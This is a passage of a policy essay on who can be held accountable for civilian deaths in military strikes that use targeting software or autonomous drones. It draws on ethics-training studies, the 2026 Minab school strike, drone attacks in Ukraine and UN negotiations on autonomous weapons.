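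### What training changes

Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, studied an American brigade of about 3,500 soldiers in Iraq. In the winter of 2007–08, officers and sergeants led their own subordinates through a 60- to 90-minute session, where they discussed clips from war films such as *Platoon* and explained how they expected soldiers to treat civilians. The researchers compared anonymous answers from 397 soldiers surveyed before the training with those from 421 surveyed about three months after it.

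| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Had damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Had seen a member of the unit mistreat a civilian | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Had hit or kicked a civilian unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Would report a member of the unit for mistreating a civilian | 36.0% | 58.9% |

The fall in hitting and kicking could have been due to chance, but the other three changes were too large for that. Misconduct usually became more common the longer soldiers stayed in Iraq, and the second group had seen more of some kinds of combat, which makes the improvement more striking. But the researchers could not assign soldiers to the training at random. Soldiers who had just heard their leaders condemn misconduct may also have been less willing to admit it, even anonymously.

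The training did not rely on good will alone. It told soldiers that the military justice system must deal with the killing of civilians, and it encouraged them to report one another. Suppose three soldiers see a comrade beat a civilian, and each decides independently whether to report it. Using the figures from before the training, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.64³ ≈ 0.74

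With the figures from after the training, the chance that someone will report a crime rises to 1 − 0.411³ ≈ 0.93. Real soldiers influence one another and may not do what they say they would, so the true chances are probably lower. Still, the example shows how training can strengthen deterrence by making reporting more likely.

Research on the American army suggests the same. *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war* (Bell, 2024) surveyed 1,126 officer trainees, some at the start of training and some at the end. Cadets finishing the four-year course at West Point put the safety of civilians above that of their own unit. Shorter or part-time courses hardly changed that choice, but they made trainees more willing to put civilians ahead of a military objective. A comparison group of civilian students showed no change.

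Bell also asked veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan about their commanders. The veterans reported that West Point graduates enforced the law of war more than other officers did, but were no stricter about other rules. They also reported that units gave protecting civilians higher priority when their leaders called it the right thing to do. The same veterans described both the leader and the unit, so those who admired their commander may have remembered the unit's conduct more favourably too.

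Ordinary classroom teaching seems to achieve much less. *Compromised Conscience*, a review of research on moral injury, reports that more than 28% of soldiers and 31% of marines surveyed in Iraq had faced ethical situations in which they did not know what to do, despite having had ethics training. *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations* says that few researchers have studied whether training with realistic scenarios improves ethical decisions, and cites Warner and colleagues as a notable exception.

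### Schwarz on responsibility and the law

All of these studies judge soldiers by whether they follow rules or spare civilians. The political theorist Elke Schwarz thinks responsibility involves more. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (*Ethics & International Affairs*, 2026), she complains that debates about "responsible AI" have largely narrowed to whether systems comply with the law of war. A lawful attack can still be unethical, and an army that checks only whether its software is compliant may never ask whether the software is making war more violent.

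Schwarz traces the word "responsibility" to Latin terms for pledging something in return. In her view, to be responsible is to answer to other people, including everyone an attack affects, and to regard them as human beings rather than data points. If she is right, even an army that punished every violation could lack responsibility, because its officers might obey each rule for fear of a court-martial without ever considering the family living at the coordinates on their screen.

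Schwarz's essay is about ethics rather than deterrence, and the history of a word cannot settle what armies owe to civilians. But her view fits Bell's finding that units protected civilians more when their leaders appealed to what was right. It also points to a limit of sanctions. An army can punish an officer for skipping a required check, but the threat of punishment can hardly make her care about what she finds. A defender of sanctions can reply that civilians are safer if she makes the check, whatever her motive.

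### Accountability and over-reliance on machines

With decision-support systems, it matters whether people check the machine more carefully when they expect to be held responsible for the result. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error that people make when they rely too much on automation. A pilot makes an error of omission if he overlooks an engine fire because no alarm sounds. He makes an error of commission if he follows a computerised checklist and shuts down a healthy engine, although his instruments show that it is working.

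In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested whether accountability reduces this bias in two groups of people. Participants who felt accountable were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more often, so this does not prove that accountability made the participants more careful.

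In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a better test, in which they decided who would be accountable and for what. Making people accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. An army that holds its officers accountable mainly for how many targets they process should not expect the same benefit.

This early work concerned social accountability, the expectation of having to justify oneself to others, and nobody faced prison. It therefore supports the claim that having to explain a decision may be enough to make people check a machine, which is milder than the premise about sanctions. The effect probably does not hold for an officer with 20 seconds per target, because however motivated she is, she has no time to examine the evidence.

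A recent experiment with 2,784 people, *Bias in the Loop*, suggests that the design of a task also affects how careful people are. Participants checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct every error they flagged. If a military program lets an officer approve a target with one click but makes her justify a rejection in writing, the army is in effect penalising careful officers with a little extra work.

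People may also feel less responsible when a machine is involved. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom Davey (2016) interviewed for *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?*, argues that the less predictable a weapon is, the less responsible commanders feel for it. He thinks commanders will accept responsibility for a weapon only if they can control it. Asaro offers no measurements, but if he is right, a commander may not connect the threat of punishment with his own choices.

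### When fear of blame backfires

The threat of punishment can even make an officer trust a machine more than she should. Suppose a program recommends a strike and she suspects that it has chosen the wrong building. Let *q* be the chance, in her estimate, that the program is wrong. If she approves a mistaken strike, she can say that she followed an approved system, so she expects blame worth 10. If she rejects a correct recommendation and an enemy rocket crew escapes, she expects blame worth 40 for overruling the system. An officer who cared only about blame would reject the strike only if

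40 × (1 − *q*) < 10 × *q*

She would reject the strike only if she thought the chance of hitting the wrong building, *q*, was above 0.8, so she would approve it at 0.75. The threshold would fall to 0.5 if the army punished both mistakes equally, and to 0.2 if it swapped the two penalties. Raising both penalties in proportion would not make her more careful, because the threshold would stay the same.

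An army can also make the opposite mistake and blame officers too readily for trusting a good system. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2020) had one person make decisions with an automated aid while another watched. The decision-makers tended to attribute bad outcomes to the system more than to their own limitations. The observers took too little account of what the system could do when they judged how responsible the person was. A board of inquiry is in the observer's position. If officers expect the board to blame them for every failure, they may overrule the machine when it is right, and civilians may die as a result.

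Fear of blame can also lead people to hide mistakes. The best evidence for this in armed forces concerns misconduct between people, such as the loyal silence that Terry and McQuinn describe. After the training in Iraq, the share of soldiers in the brigade who said they would report a comrade for killing an innocent civilian rose from 41.6% to 64.4%. Part of the training explained that investigations after combat also reassure soldiers who acted properly and help the army to learn. Warner and colleagues could not tell which part of the session caused the change, but it is possible that soldiers report more when they fear investigations less.

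An army that punishes honest mistakes as well as careless ones may deter less carelessness than an army that punishes only careless ones. This is because if strict liability leads soldiers to hide their mistakes, careless soldiers become harder to catch.

### How much the argument can claim

There is better evidence that good will is not enough to make soldiers careful than that sanctions make up for its limits. Fighters often endorse rules that they do not follow, but no study described here isolates the effect of punishment on how carefully soldiers use a weapon. Comrades, leaders and the fear of retaliation also restrain soldiers, so not every careful act requires a sanction. It is unknown whether an army could rely on these other restraints alone, because the soldiers in these studies all served in armies that could punish them.

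The threat of punishment is most likely to make officers more careful when they think they will probably be found out, have the time and information to act differently, and can expect fair treatment if they were careful. A commander who orders a machine to attack civilians knows what he is doing, so the threat could deter him, but an officer who has only seconds to review a target may have no chance to be careful.

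A board of inquiry that can dismiss officers could meet these conditions without a criminal conviction, if it can establish who skipped a check.

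## What happened after the strikes of 2026 and earlier ones

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American cruise missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Some of the staff who planned the strike had relied on AI-enabled software, and there is no sign that anyone has faced a sanction. Armies have also left careless killings unpunished when they used no such software, so the impunity may come from the institution, even though it looks like a responsibility gap created by the machine. If an army can identify a careless officer and decides not to punish her, removing the software will not make it punish other careless officers.

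### How a school stayed on the target list

The Pentagon has not published its investigation. The fullest account, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* in the Los Angeles Times, draws on Bloomberg's interviews with officials involved in the investigation. Anyone can check the satellite images it describes, but its claims about people's decisions rely on anonymous officials, some of whom may have wanted to shift blame away from their own offices.

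The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from soon after the strike, the school was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, when a fence went up, watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. Commercial images from 2018 show brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies target data to the American military, still classed the building as part of the base.

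Its staff had about a decade to correct the entry. To prove one of them at fault, an investigator would have to find someone whose job was to recheck this site. If nobody had that job, the fault lies with the managers who let old entries remain indefinitely.

In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Officials reviewed the building again in later years without correcting the database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, so they have more to explain than the analyst does.

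NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a *New York Times* report that targeting staff used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. Such an image would date from about 2019, when the painted walls and the pitch had already been visible from space for a year. Either the image was poor or nobody looked at it closely. Relying on a poor image would still be hard to defend, since newer images of the site were on sale.

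The schedule made all this worse. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The president, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, could have allowed more time or attacked fewer targets. Ordering a fast campaign is not an offence, but speed is a weak excuse for this mistake, because the building could not move and the United States and Israel chose the day the war began. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare a target with a recent image, about 63 analysts could check 1,000 targets in one eight-hour day.

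### What the staff expected of Maven

Central Command planned the strikes with Palantir's Maven system, which combines more than 150 kinds of data. Staff had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets in earlier wars, but much of that work took minutes with Maven. The Minab site went into the system with its old label and was among the targets recommended for the first day.

Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Zee News also found no evidence of a malfunction. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* says the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided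 on its own to attack the school. It also notes that Cooper has said humans kept the final authority over what to attack.

The staff thought the program was checking the data, while the company says this was never its job. Who was at fault depends on where the staff got the idea. If they had been told in training to check the data themselves, they were careless. If not, the people who designed the training share the blame, and if Palantir's employees encouraged the belief, so does the company. Two people familiar with the contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but that users often understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

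After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies. The addition suggests that an automatic check was feasible before the war, but it does not prove that the company was required to provide one to the military. An investigator could ask who had considered such a check earlier and why nobody had built it.

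### The review that nobody had to carry out

Specialists in civilian protection might have asked what the building was, but Hegseth had cut their numbers across several teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, although Talking Points Memo reports that the military refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), senators wrote that Hegseth had reportedly overruled top military leaders to make the cuts, which also removed these specialists from the teams that develop targets.

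None of the remaining specialists reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to keep the specialists out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, so whoever skipped this one may not have broken any rule. It is unclear whether a review would have saved the school. Current and former staff told ProPublica it was impossible to know whether a stronger team could have prevented civilian casualties in Iran.

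Hegseth made the cuts, so responsibility for them is easy to trace. But it is hard to connect them to these particular deaths, and his penalty would most likely be political. In *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, DeCamp (2026) reports that Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, introduced a resolution in September to impeach Hegseth, which cites the bombing of the school.

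### Who could face a charge

Central Command's targeting officers, its lawyers and the commander who approves the target share the duty to verify it before a strike, according to Just Security. Under American doctrine, targeting officers should use current data and not simply accept a label from a database. A lawyer who saw only the old label would have had little reason to object.

Just Security considers dereliction of duty, an offence under Article 92 of the American military code, the most realistic charge. A prosecutor would have to prove that an officer had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to perform it, even if only through negligence. The prosecutor would not have to prove that the officer meant to hit a school. The strongest case would be against officers who turned the old label into coordinates without looking at a recent image.

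However, Article 92 applies only to people in uniform, so Hegseth and Palantir's engineers cannot be charged under it. A general who only set a fast pace may not have neglected any specific duty. The charge therefore best fits the people who had the least control over the schedule and the staffing. Convicting one of them might make other targeting officers more careful, but it would give a future defence secretary no reason to keep the civilian-protection teams.

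Someone may have had one more chance to save lives. Just Security's early account describes three missiles, the second of which hit a prayer room where the principal had gathered the children after the first explosion. Later reports describe two missiles. If someone saw the first explosion and could still have diverted the next missile, failing to do so would be a separate fault, but nobody had that choice if the missiles were already on their way with fixed coordinates.

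### The UN finding and the American response

On 17 September a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and at a sports complex in Lamerd. Central Command denies attacking Lamerd. According to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), the mission concluded that the school building at Minab was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile.

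The mission thought the United States had been reckless, not just negligent, in failing to verify the target, and was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission also said the United States had relied on intelligence about a senior Iranian commander at the site, which Bloomberg's account does not mention. If that is right, someone had a recent reason to look at the site, which makes the use of the old image even harder to excuse.

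This finding concerns what the United States knew, but a criminal court would need a particular person who knew it. The analyst knew in 2019 that the site had changed but could not have known about an attack seven years later, and the planners, if the officials are right, did not know about the change. The American military as a whole had enough information to spare the school, but possibly no individual in it did. This is the problem of many hands applied to knowledge, and it could also have arisen if the records had been kept on paper.

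Lawyers disagree about how serious an obstacle this is. According to Just Security, an error from an outdated database falls well short of the intent the Rome Statute requires. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, argues that the attack may still be criminal if recklessness led to it. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* goes further and argues that the failure was so apparent that the targeting staff could hardly deny having at least accepted the risk. That conclusion seems too strong for an officer who saw a picture of what looked like part of a base, but it would fit a planner who knew that many labels on the list were years old and sent the list forward unchecked.

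The mission's report is not binding, and the mission cannot bring criminal cases (CNA, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). In practice, any trial of an American officer would depend on American authorities.

*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that by 5 March an initial internal investigation had found that American forces were likely responsible. In public, President Trump at first blamed Iran, and on 24 June, more than three months after that finding, he still said "I don't think it was us". In July he told Fox News that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

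Hegseth announced on 13 March that a general from outside Central Command would lead a full investigation. Such inquiries are administrative, as Just Security's *In the U.S. Strike on an Iranian School* explains. The investigating officer can recommend discipline, an apology or payments to the families, and should refer any sign of a crime to criminal investigators. Cooper told Congress in May that the case was complex because the school stood on an active missile base. In July more than two dozen senators demanded the findings within a week.

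The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that the investigation into the strike had been nearly complete for several months, and that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until at least after the elections on 3 November. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the Pentagon to hand over the report. In early December there was no sign of a published report or a sanction.

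If the officials' account is accurate, investigators traced the error within months to a specific database entry, note and set of staffing decisions, so the software does not seem to have stopped them from finding out what went wrong. They may not yet know who was criminally negligent, but a reprimand requires much less proof.

### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Nobody seriously disputes these facts, but the claim that the drone was autonomous comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, whom the *New York Times* interviewed.

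Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the investigators' evidence. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found no antenna for contact with an operator, but found cameras and a small Nvidia computer. Its data were not encrypted, so they could read stored images of the terrain and code that, they said, showed which objects the drone had learned to attack. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a missing antenna alone would not prove much, since a drone can also follow a programmed route. The code is better evidence, but reporters saw such computers only in two other drones, and the published article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians.

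According to the Ukrainian account, Russian operators sent the drone to a specific petrol station, where its software would choose an object to hit, probably a propane tank. But Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators programmed it to destroy propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded there before reaching a tank, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. The immediate cause of the three deaths therefore seems to be a steering failure, and the choice of target hardly mattered, since a simple missile on a fixed course could have hit the same building.

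Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended these deaths, given that the operators selected a category of target and not a victim. But a prosecutor would not have to show that they wanted to kill these three people, because directing an attack at a civilian object is itself a war crime. If the station served ordinary motorists, the people who sent the drone there aimed at a civilian object, whether the software then selected a tank or a pump. If the station supplied the Ukrainian army, it may have been a lawful target. The operators' guilt would then depend on how much civilian harm they expected, and someone would also have to justify testing experimental software over a city.

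Nvidia confirmed that it made the computers in the reporters' photographs. It said it does not sell them in Russia but cannot track those that pass through resellers. The computers cost a few hundred dollars each, and students and start-ups buy them for many kinds of projects, so it is hard to fault the manufacturer for this use. It would make more sense to penalize a dealer who knowingly broke export restrictions.

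The Russian army presumably knows which soldiers chose the petrol station and which developers trained the software, so they could in principle be identified. Nothing suggests that Russia has investigated any of them. Ukraine has the wreckage but does not have the suspects, and it would face the same difficulty if a Russian pilot had flown the drone by hand.

### The Ukrainian test near Bakhmut

An earlier use of autonomous drones became public only in June 2026. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut in 2024 with no link to a pilot, and that their software picked out and attacked targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, according to Tom's Hardware. The Ukrainians later inspected the area with piloted drones and concluded that the attack had killed "a couple of soldiers" and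 destroyed a truck.

This account depends largely on Kokhanovskyy, who is building a battery of 64 autonomous drones and wants looser rules for them, so Small Wars Journal qualifies its discussion of the test with "if true". It also reports that Ukraine's rules currently prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. If that rule applied in 2024, whoever approved the test may have broken it and could face discipline, whether or not anyone died wrongfully.

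The killings may have been lawful, since soldiers may attack enemy soldiers. But they may not attack an enemy who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and nobody was watching when these drones struck. Film of a body from a piloted drone that arrives later cannot show whether the man had raised his hands. An investigator could easily find out who launched the ten drones without ever learning whether they had killed anyone unlawfully.

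This gap does come from the machines, or at least from using them without a video link. A pilot would have seen the man surrender, and a recording might have preserved the evidence. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes the same problem where an enemy jams radio signals, because nobody can verify what a drone detected, even after the strike.

Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* observes that neither the Bakhmut drones nor the one in Zaporizhzhia adapted to battlefield data. They are therefore poor examples of the learning machines that worried Matthias.

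### Strikes that people decided

In three earlier attacks, people chose the wrong target without software that proposes or selects targets. The table compares what followed those attacks with what followed the strikes at Minab and Zaporizhzhia. It leaves out Bakhmut, where there is no evidence of a wrongful death.

| Strike | Deaths | Findings | Known sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, 2015 | 42 | Breaches of the law of war, but no war crime, because nobody meant to hit a hospital | Removal from command, reprimands and other measures for 16 service members, with no criminal charges |
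| Family in Kabul, 2021 | 10, including seven children | Mistakes, but no breach of the law and no criminal negligence | None |
| World Central Kitchen convoy, Gaza, 2024 | 7 aid workers | Serious mistakes and breaches of army procedure | Dismissal of two officers and reprimands for three commanders |
| School in Minab, 2026 | More than 150 | Pentagon report unpublished; UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime | None |
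| Petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | 3 | No known Russian inquiry | None |

In Kunduz, the crew of an American gunship was looking for a building the Taliban had seized but instead fired at a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières. The military's inquiry, released in April 2016, described a chain of errors much like the one at Minab. The crew had taken off in a hurry without the list of protected sites, and equipment on the plane had failed. About a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to a headquarters that had the list, but nobody there noticed that the hospital was on it.

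Although the blame was spread widely, the military took action against 16 people, including a general. Médecins Sans Frontières thought the penalties were far too light for destroying a hospital and wanted an independent inquiry. Still, the case shows that an army can divide sanctions among many people when each contributed to a mistake.

In Kabul, American forces watched a white car for hours, believing its driver was preparing a bomb attack, and then struck it. The driver worked for an aid organisation. Officials said the strike had destroyed a vehicle full of explosives, until The New York Times found that it had killed ten members of one family. The Air Force's inspector general blamed poor communication and the watchers' tendency to see what they expected. In December 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' recommendation to punish no one.

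The Biden administration responded to the Kabul strike with an institutional reform, building up the civilian-protection staff. A reform without a sanction may save more lives than a reprimand, but this one lasted only until a new defence secretary, Hegseth, disagreed with it and cut the staff.

The World Central Kitchen charity had coordinated its convoy's route with the Israeli army, but Israeli drone operators hit three of its vehicles one after another because they believed gunmen were inside. Four days after the attack, the army published its findings and announced dismissals. An inquiry this fast is unlikely to have examined everything, but the army evidently had little difficulty identifying officers at fault.

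The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade resembles Minab more closely. American aircraft killed three people there after officials had reportedly relied on an outdated map. The following year the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. An institution can therefore find people to hold responsible for outdated information.

### What the comparison can show

Two of the three strikes in the table that people decided led to sanctions, and neither of the two that involved targeting software did. That is the pattern one would expect if machines caused impunity. But if sanctions had fallen on two of these five strikes at random, the chance that both would be among the three human decisions would be

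(3/5) × (2/4) = 0.3

A pattern that arises by chance three times in ten is very weak evidence. The cases are also not a random sample. They are famous because many people died, the victims worked for well-known charities, or the technology was new.

The strikes also differ in many ways besides the use of software, including that three different armies carried them out. The dead in Gaza included citizens of Australia, Britain and Poland, whose governments could press Israel for answers, and the victims in Kunduz had an international organisation to speak for them. The children killed in Minab were citizens of a country at war with the United States. Minab is also the most recent American case, and punishments could still follow, although the inquiry has already taken longer than those into Kunduz and Kabul.

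The American strike in Kunduz, Afghanistan, led to 16 sanctions, which is enough to show that a long chain of small mistakes does not make sanctions impossible. An American strike in Kabul six years later led to none, even though no machine chose the target. People can therefore go unpunished without such a machine being involved, and targeting software does not explain why the two outcomes differed.

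In a 2020 study summarised by Just Security, researchers reviewed more than 200 American investigations into civilian harm. They found that signals from senior commanders can shape what an investigation covers and how it ends, and that investigators relied mainly on the military's own records and rarely interviewed survivors. These weaknesses predate the use of Maven in Iran. The study mainly concerns the quality of investigations and does not show how often better ones would have led to punishment.

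The reluctance to punish may extend to the deaths of Americans as well as foreigners. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait. According to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), soldiers said commanders had ignored warnings about the port's poor defences. The readable parts of the Army's report recommend commendations but no discipline. More than 50 pages are blank, so the full report may be more critical.

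Machines may still make it harder to hold people accountable. Because software was involved at Minab, everyone could blame someone else. The staff could say that they had expected Maven to catch the error, and Palantir could say that the data belonged to the government. An institution that would rather not punish anyone may welcome such explanations. To measure the software's effect on accountability, researchers would need to compare many strikes by the same army, with and without the software, that had similar victims and publicity.

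The unpublished report on Minab could show more about where the blame lies than another comparison of famous cases. If it names officers who had a duty to check the image and did not, and Central Command still punishes none of them, the failure will be the institution's. If it concludes that nobody can establish who was relying on Maven for which check, the software will be partly to blame.

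## Whether rules and records can keep a responsible person identifiable

What the planners wrote down before the strike largely determines whether investigators can find out who relied on Maven for which check at Minab. An army could prevent some responsibility gaps by deciding in advance who has to approve what and keeping records that show whether they did. Governments have discussed such rules at the United Nations for years, and engineers know how to build much of the equipment the rules would require. But sanctioning someone also requires showing that they were at fault, which a record of names and times may not do.

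### What governments have agreed

By December 2025, the UN expert group on autonomous weapons (the GGE on LAWS) had provisionally agreed, in the accountability section of a draft, that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons, since "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Under the draft, states must ensure individual accountability, partly by operating the weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control". They must also be able to investigate and report possible violations and take "appropriate action".

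Under the draft, a human has to assess the legal obligations, and the people responsible for using a weapon have to be able to anticipate and control its effects. States should also give their personnel training, instructions and displays they can understand. These provisions affect sanctions because they limit what an officer can later claim not to have known. But they do not assign these duties to particular people, so if a colonel approves a mission, a captain draws its boundary and a sergeant launches the drone, an army could follow the draft without deciding which of them has to check the map.

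Several governments objected to the section when the group met for the last time, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records that Russia wanted to delete the paragraph on investigations as interference in states' internal affairs. The United States wanted "should" instead of "must" because it thought the paragraph presented good practice as a legal obligation. Türkiye accepted that individuals can be guilty of international crimes, but considered it unsettled how this applies when a machine selects and attacks a target without human intervention. Campaigners for a binding treaty, which Türkiye opposes, have raised a similar doubt.

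Pakistan argued that nobody can establish individual accountability or investigate an attack afterwards unless the weapon's behaviour is traceable and explainable. The chair gave Türkiye much the same answer, but his draft soon became weaker. On 3 September he cut the paragraph on investigations to what he called its essence, as another United Nations transcript shows. The draft also no longer required weapons to be explainable. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, a speaker from the University of Nottingham pointed out that the passage on control no longer called for a "human" chain of command, although the passage on accountability still did. In a statement two days earlier, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch had asked governments to attach the word "human" to both judgement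 and control.

The final report, which the group adopted the next day, also left out traceability. It still contains measures on responsibility and accountability, the chair explained in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. At that meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the report creates no new legal obligations and does not require constant, direct human control, according to the United Nations.

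Even the stronger draft of December 2025 creates no offence, sets no mental element, specifies no penalty and gives victims no right to compensation. Its phrase "appropriate action" is broad enough to cover both a court-martial and a software update. States still have their older duty to punish grave breaches, but the draft adds no penalty for a commander who was careless without committing a war crime.

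In November the convention's Seventh Review Conference gave governments two years to develop an instrument. An expert group will recommend whether it should be legally binding, Anews reports. The conference chose "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the outcome, noting that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee a month earlier. Until at least late 2028, then, armies will mostly decide for themselves how to keep a responsible person identifiable.

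### Limits on area and time

The simplest method is to restrict where and for how long a weapon may search for targets. The December draft recommends this, along with limits on the types of target and the number of attacks. Such limits protect civilians directly and make it easier to say what a commander knew.

Suppose a commander sees on a video feed that a road is empty and releases a drone to attack military vehicles there. Civilian vehicles use the road at random, on average once every two hours. If the drone searches for *t* hours, the chance that at least one civilian vehicle arrives in that time is

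1 − e^(−*t*/2)

This is about 8% for a ten-minute search, so the video she saw is good evidence that no civilians will be in danger. For a six-hour search it is about 95%, and she has to rely on the drone to tell civilian vehicles from military ones. If she knows that it often cannot, she can hardly say she did not foresee the deaths.

A fixed limit also makes fault easier to prove. If her orders allow ten minutes and the records show six hours, she broke a specific rule, and an investigator does not have to work out what she thought about the risk. The breach alone would not make her a war criminal, but it could be enough to dismiss her or charge her with neglecting her duty.

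In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked for a further restriction, which earlier drafts had contained, that would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank will still be a military object an hour after a commander identifies it, but a bus that is a lawful target while it carries soldiers may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. Under this restriction, a commander who ordered an attack would have less reason to blame a later change that she could not see.

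Vague wording can greatly weaken these rules. Sri Lanka objected on 3 September to the words "as feasible" in a paragraph on human judgement, fearing they would turn a legal duty into a matter of preference during intense fighting. The same words would make a breach of an army's own rules harder to prove. A commander who exceeds a ten-minute limit has broken it, but if the limit applies only where feasible, her lawyer can argue that keeping to it was not feasible.

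### Recording who approved what

An authorisation record shows who approved an attack, on what information, within which limits and with which version of the software. An event log is the machine's record of what its sensors detected and what it did. Burak Oktenli, who writes on the governance of autonomous systems, says in an essay carried by Formosa Deportiva that a good log shows whether the sensors agreed, what probability the system gave its identification and on what basis, when each step happened, and whether its assessment wavered.

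Oktenli thinks every autonomous weapon should have a log that nobody can secretly alter. A common technique adds to each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it. Anyone who later changes an entry would have to recalculate every code that follows, and a copy of the latest code kept elsewhere would still reveal the change. This technique does not stop an army from losing the whole log or refusing to release it.

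Good records could restore deterrence where work is divided. In the earlier example of five people who shared a check, the threat of punishment failed only because the evidence was poor, so records of what each person had checked would make it effective again.

The machine's own log is less dependable than the authorisation record, which stays at the base. A drone that explodes on its target destroys any log it has not transmitted, and transmitting can reveal its position or fail because of jamming. After the explosion in Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian investigators could learn from the drone's code what it was searching for, but not who had sent it.

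A log can also be complete but wrong. Oktenli gives the example of an enemy who feeds a swarm slightly false information for weeks, so that its records look orderly while its picture of the battlefield becomes less accurate. At Minab the problem arose without enemy deception, and a flawless log would have recorded that planners approved targeting a building labelled as part of a naval base. A record of who had last checked the label, and when, would have been more useful. Oktenli similarly wants the duty to keep records to cover the data that a weapon relies on.

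An army that wants such records has to ask for them when it buys the weapon. A notice for a SIPRI briefing, published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), describes procurement as the stage at which armies specify how humans and machines will interact. Unless the contract requires the supplier to build a log of who viewed which image, investigators may find after an attack that none exists.

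### The tracing condition

A name in a record is useful only if it belongs to someone who can fairly be held responsible for the attack. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a test for this in their account of meaningful human control. They built on a familiar idea about drunk drivers. A driver may be too drunk to control his car when he hits someone, but we can trace his responsibility to his earlier, sober decision to drink.

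Their *tracing condition* requires at least one person involved in designing or using a system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. She must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may justifiably blame her for those effects because of her role. The words "in a position to" cover a commander who could have read the test results but did not.

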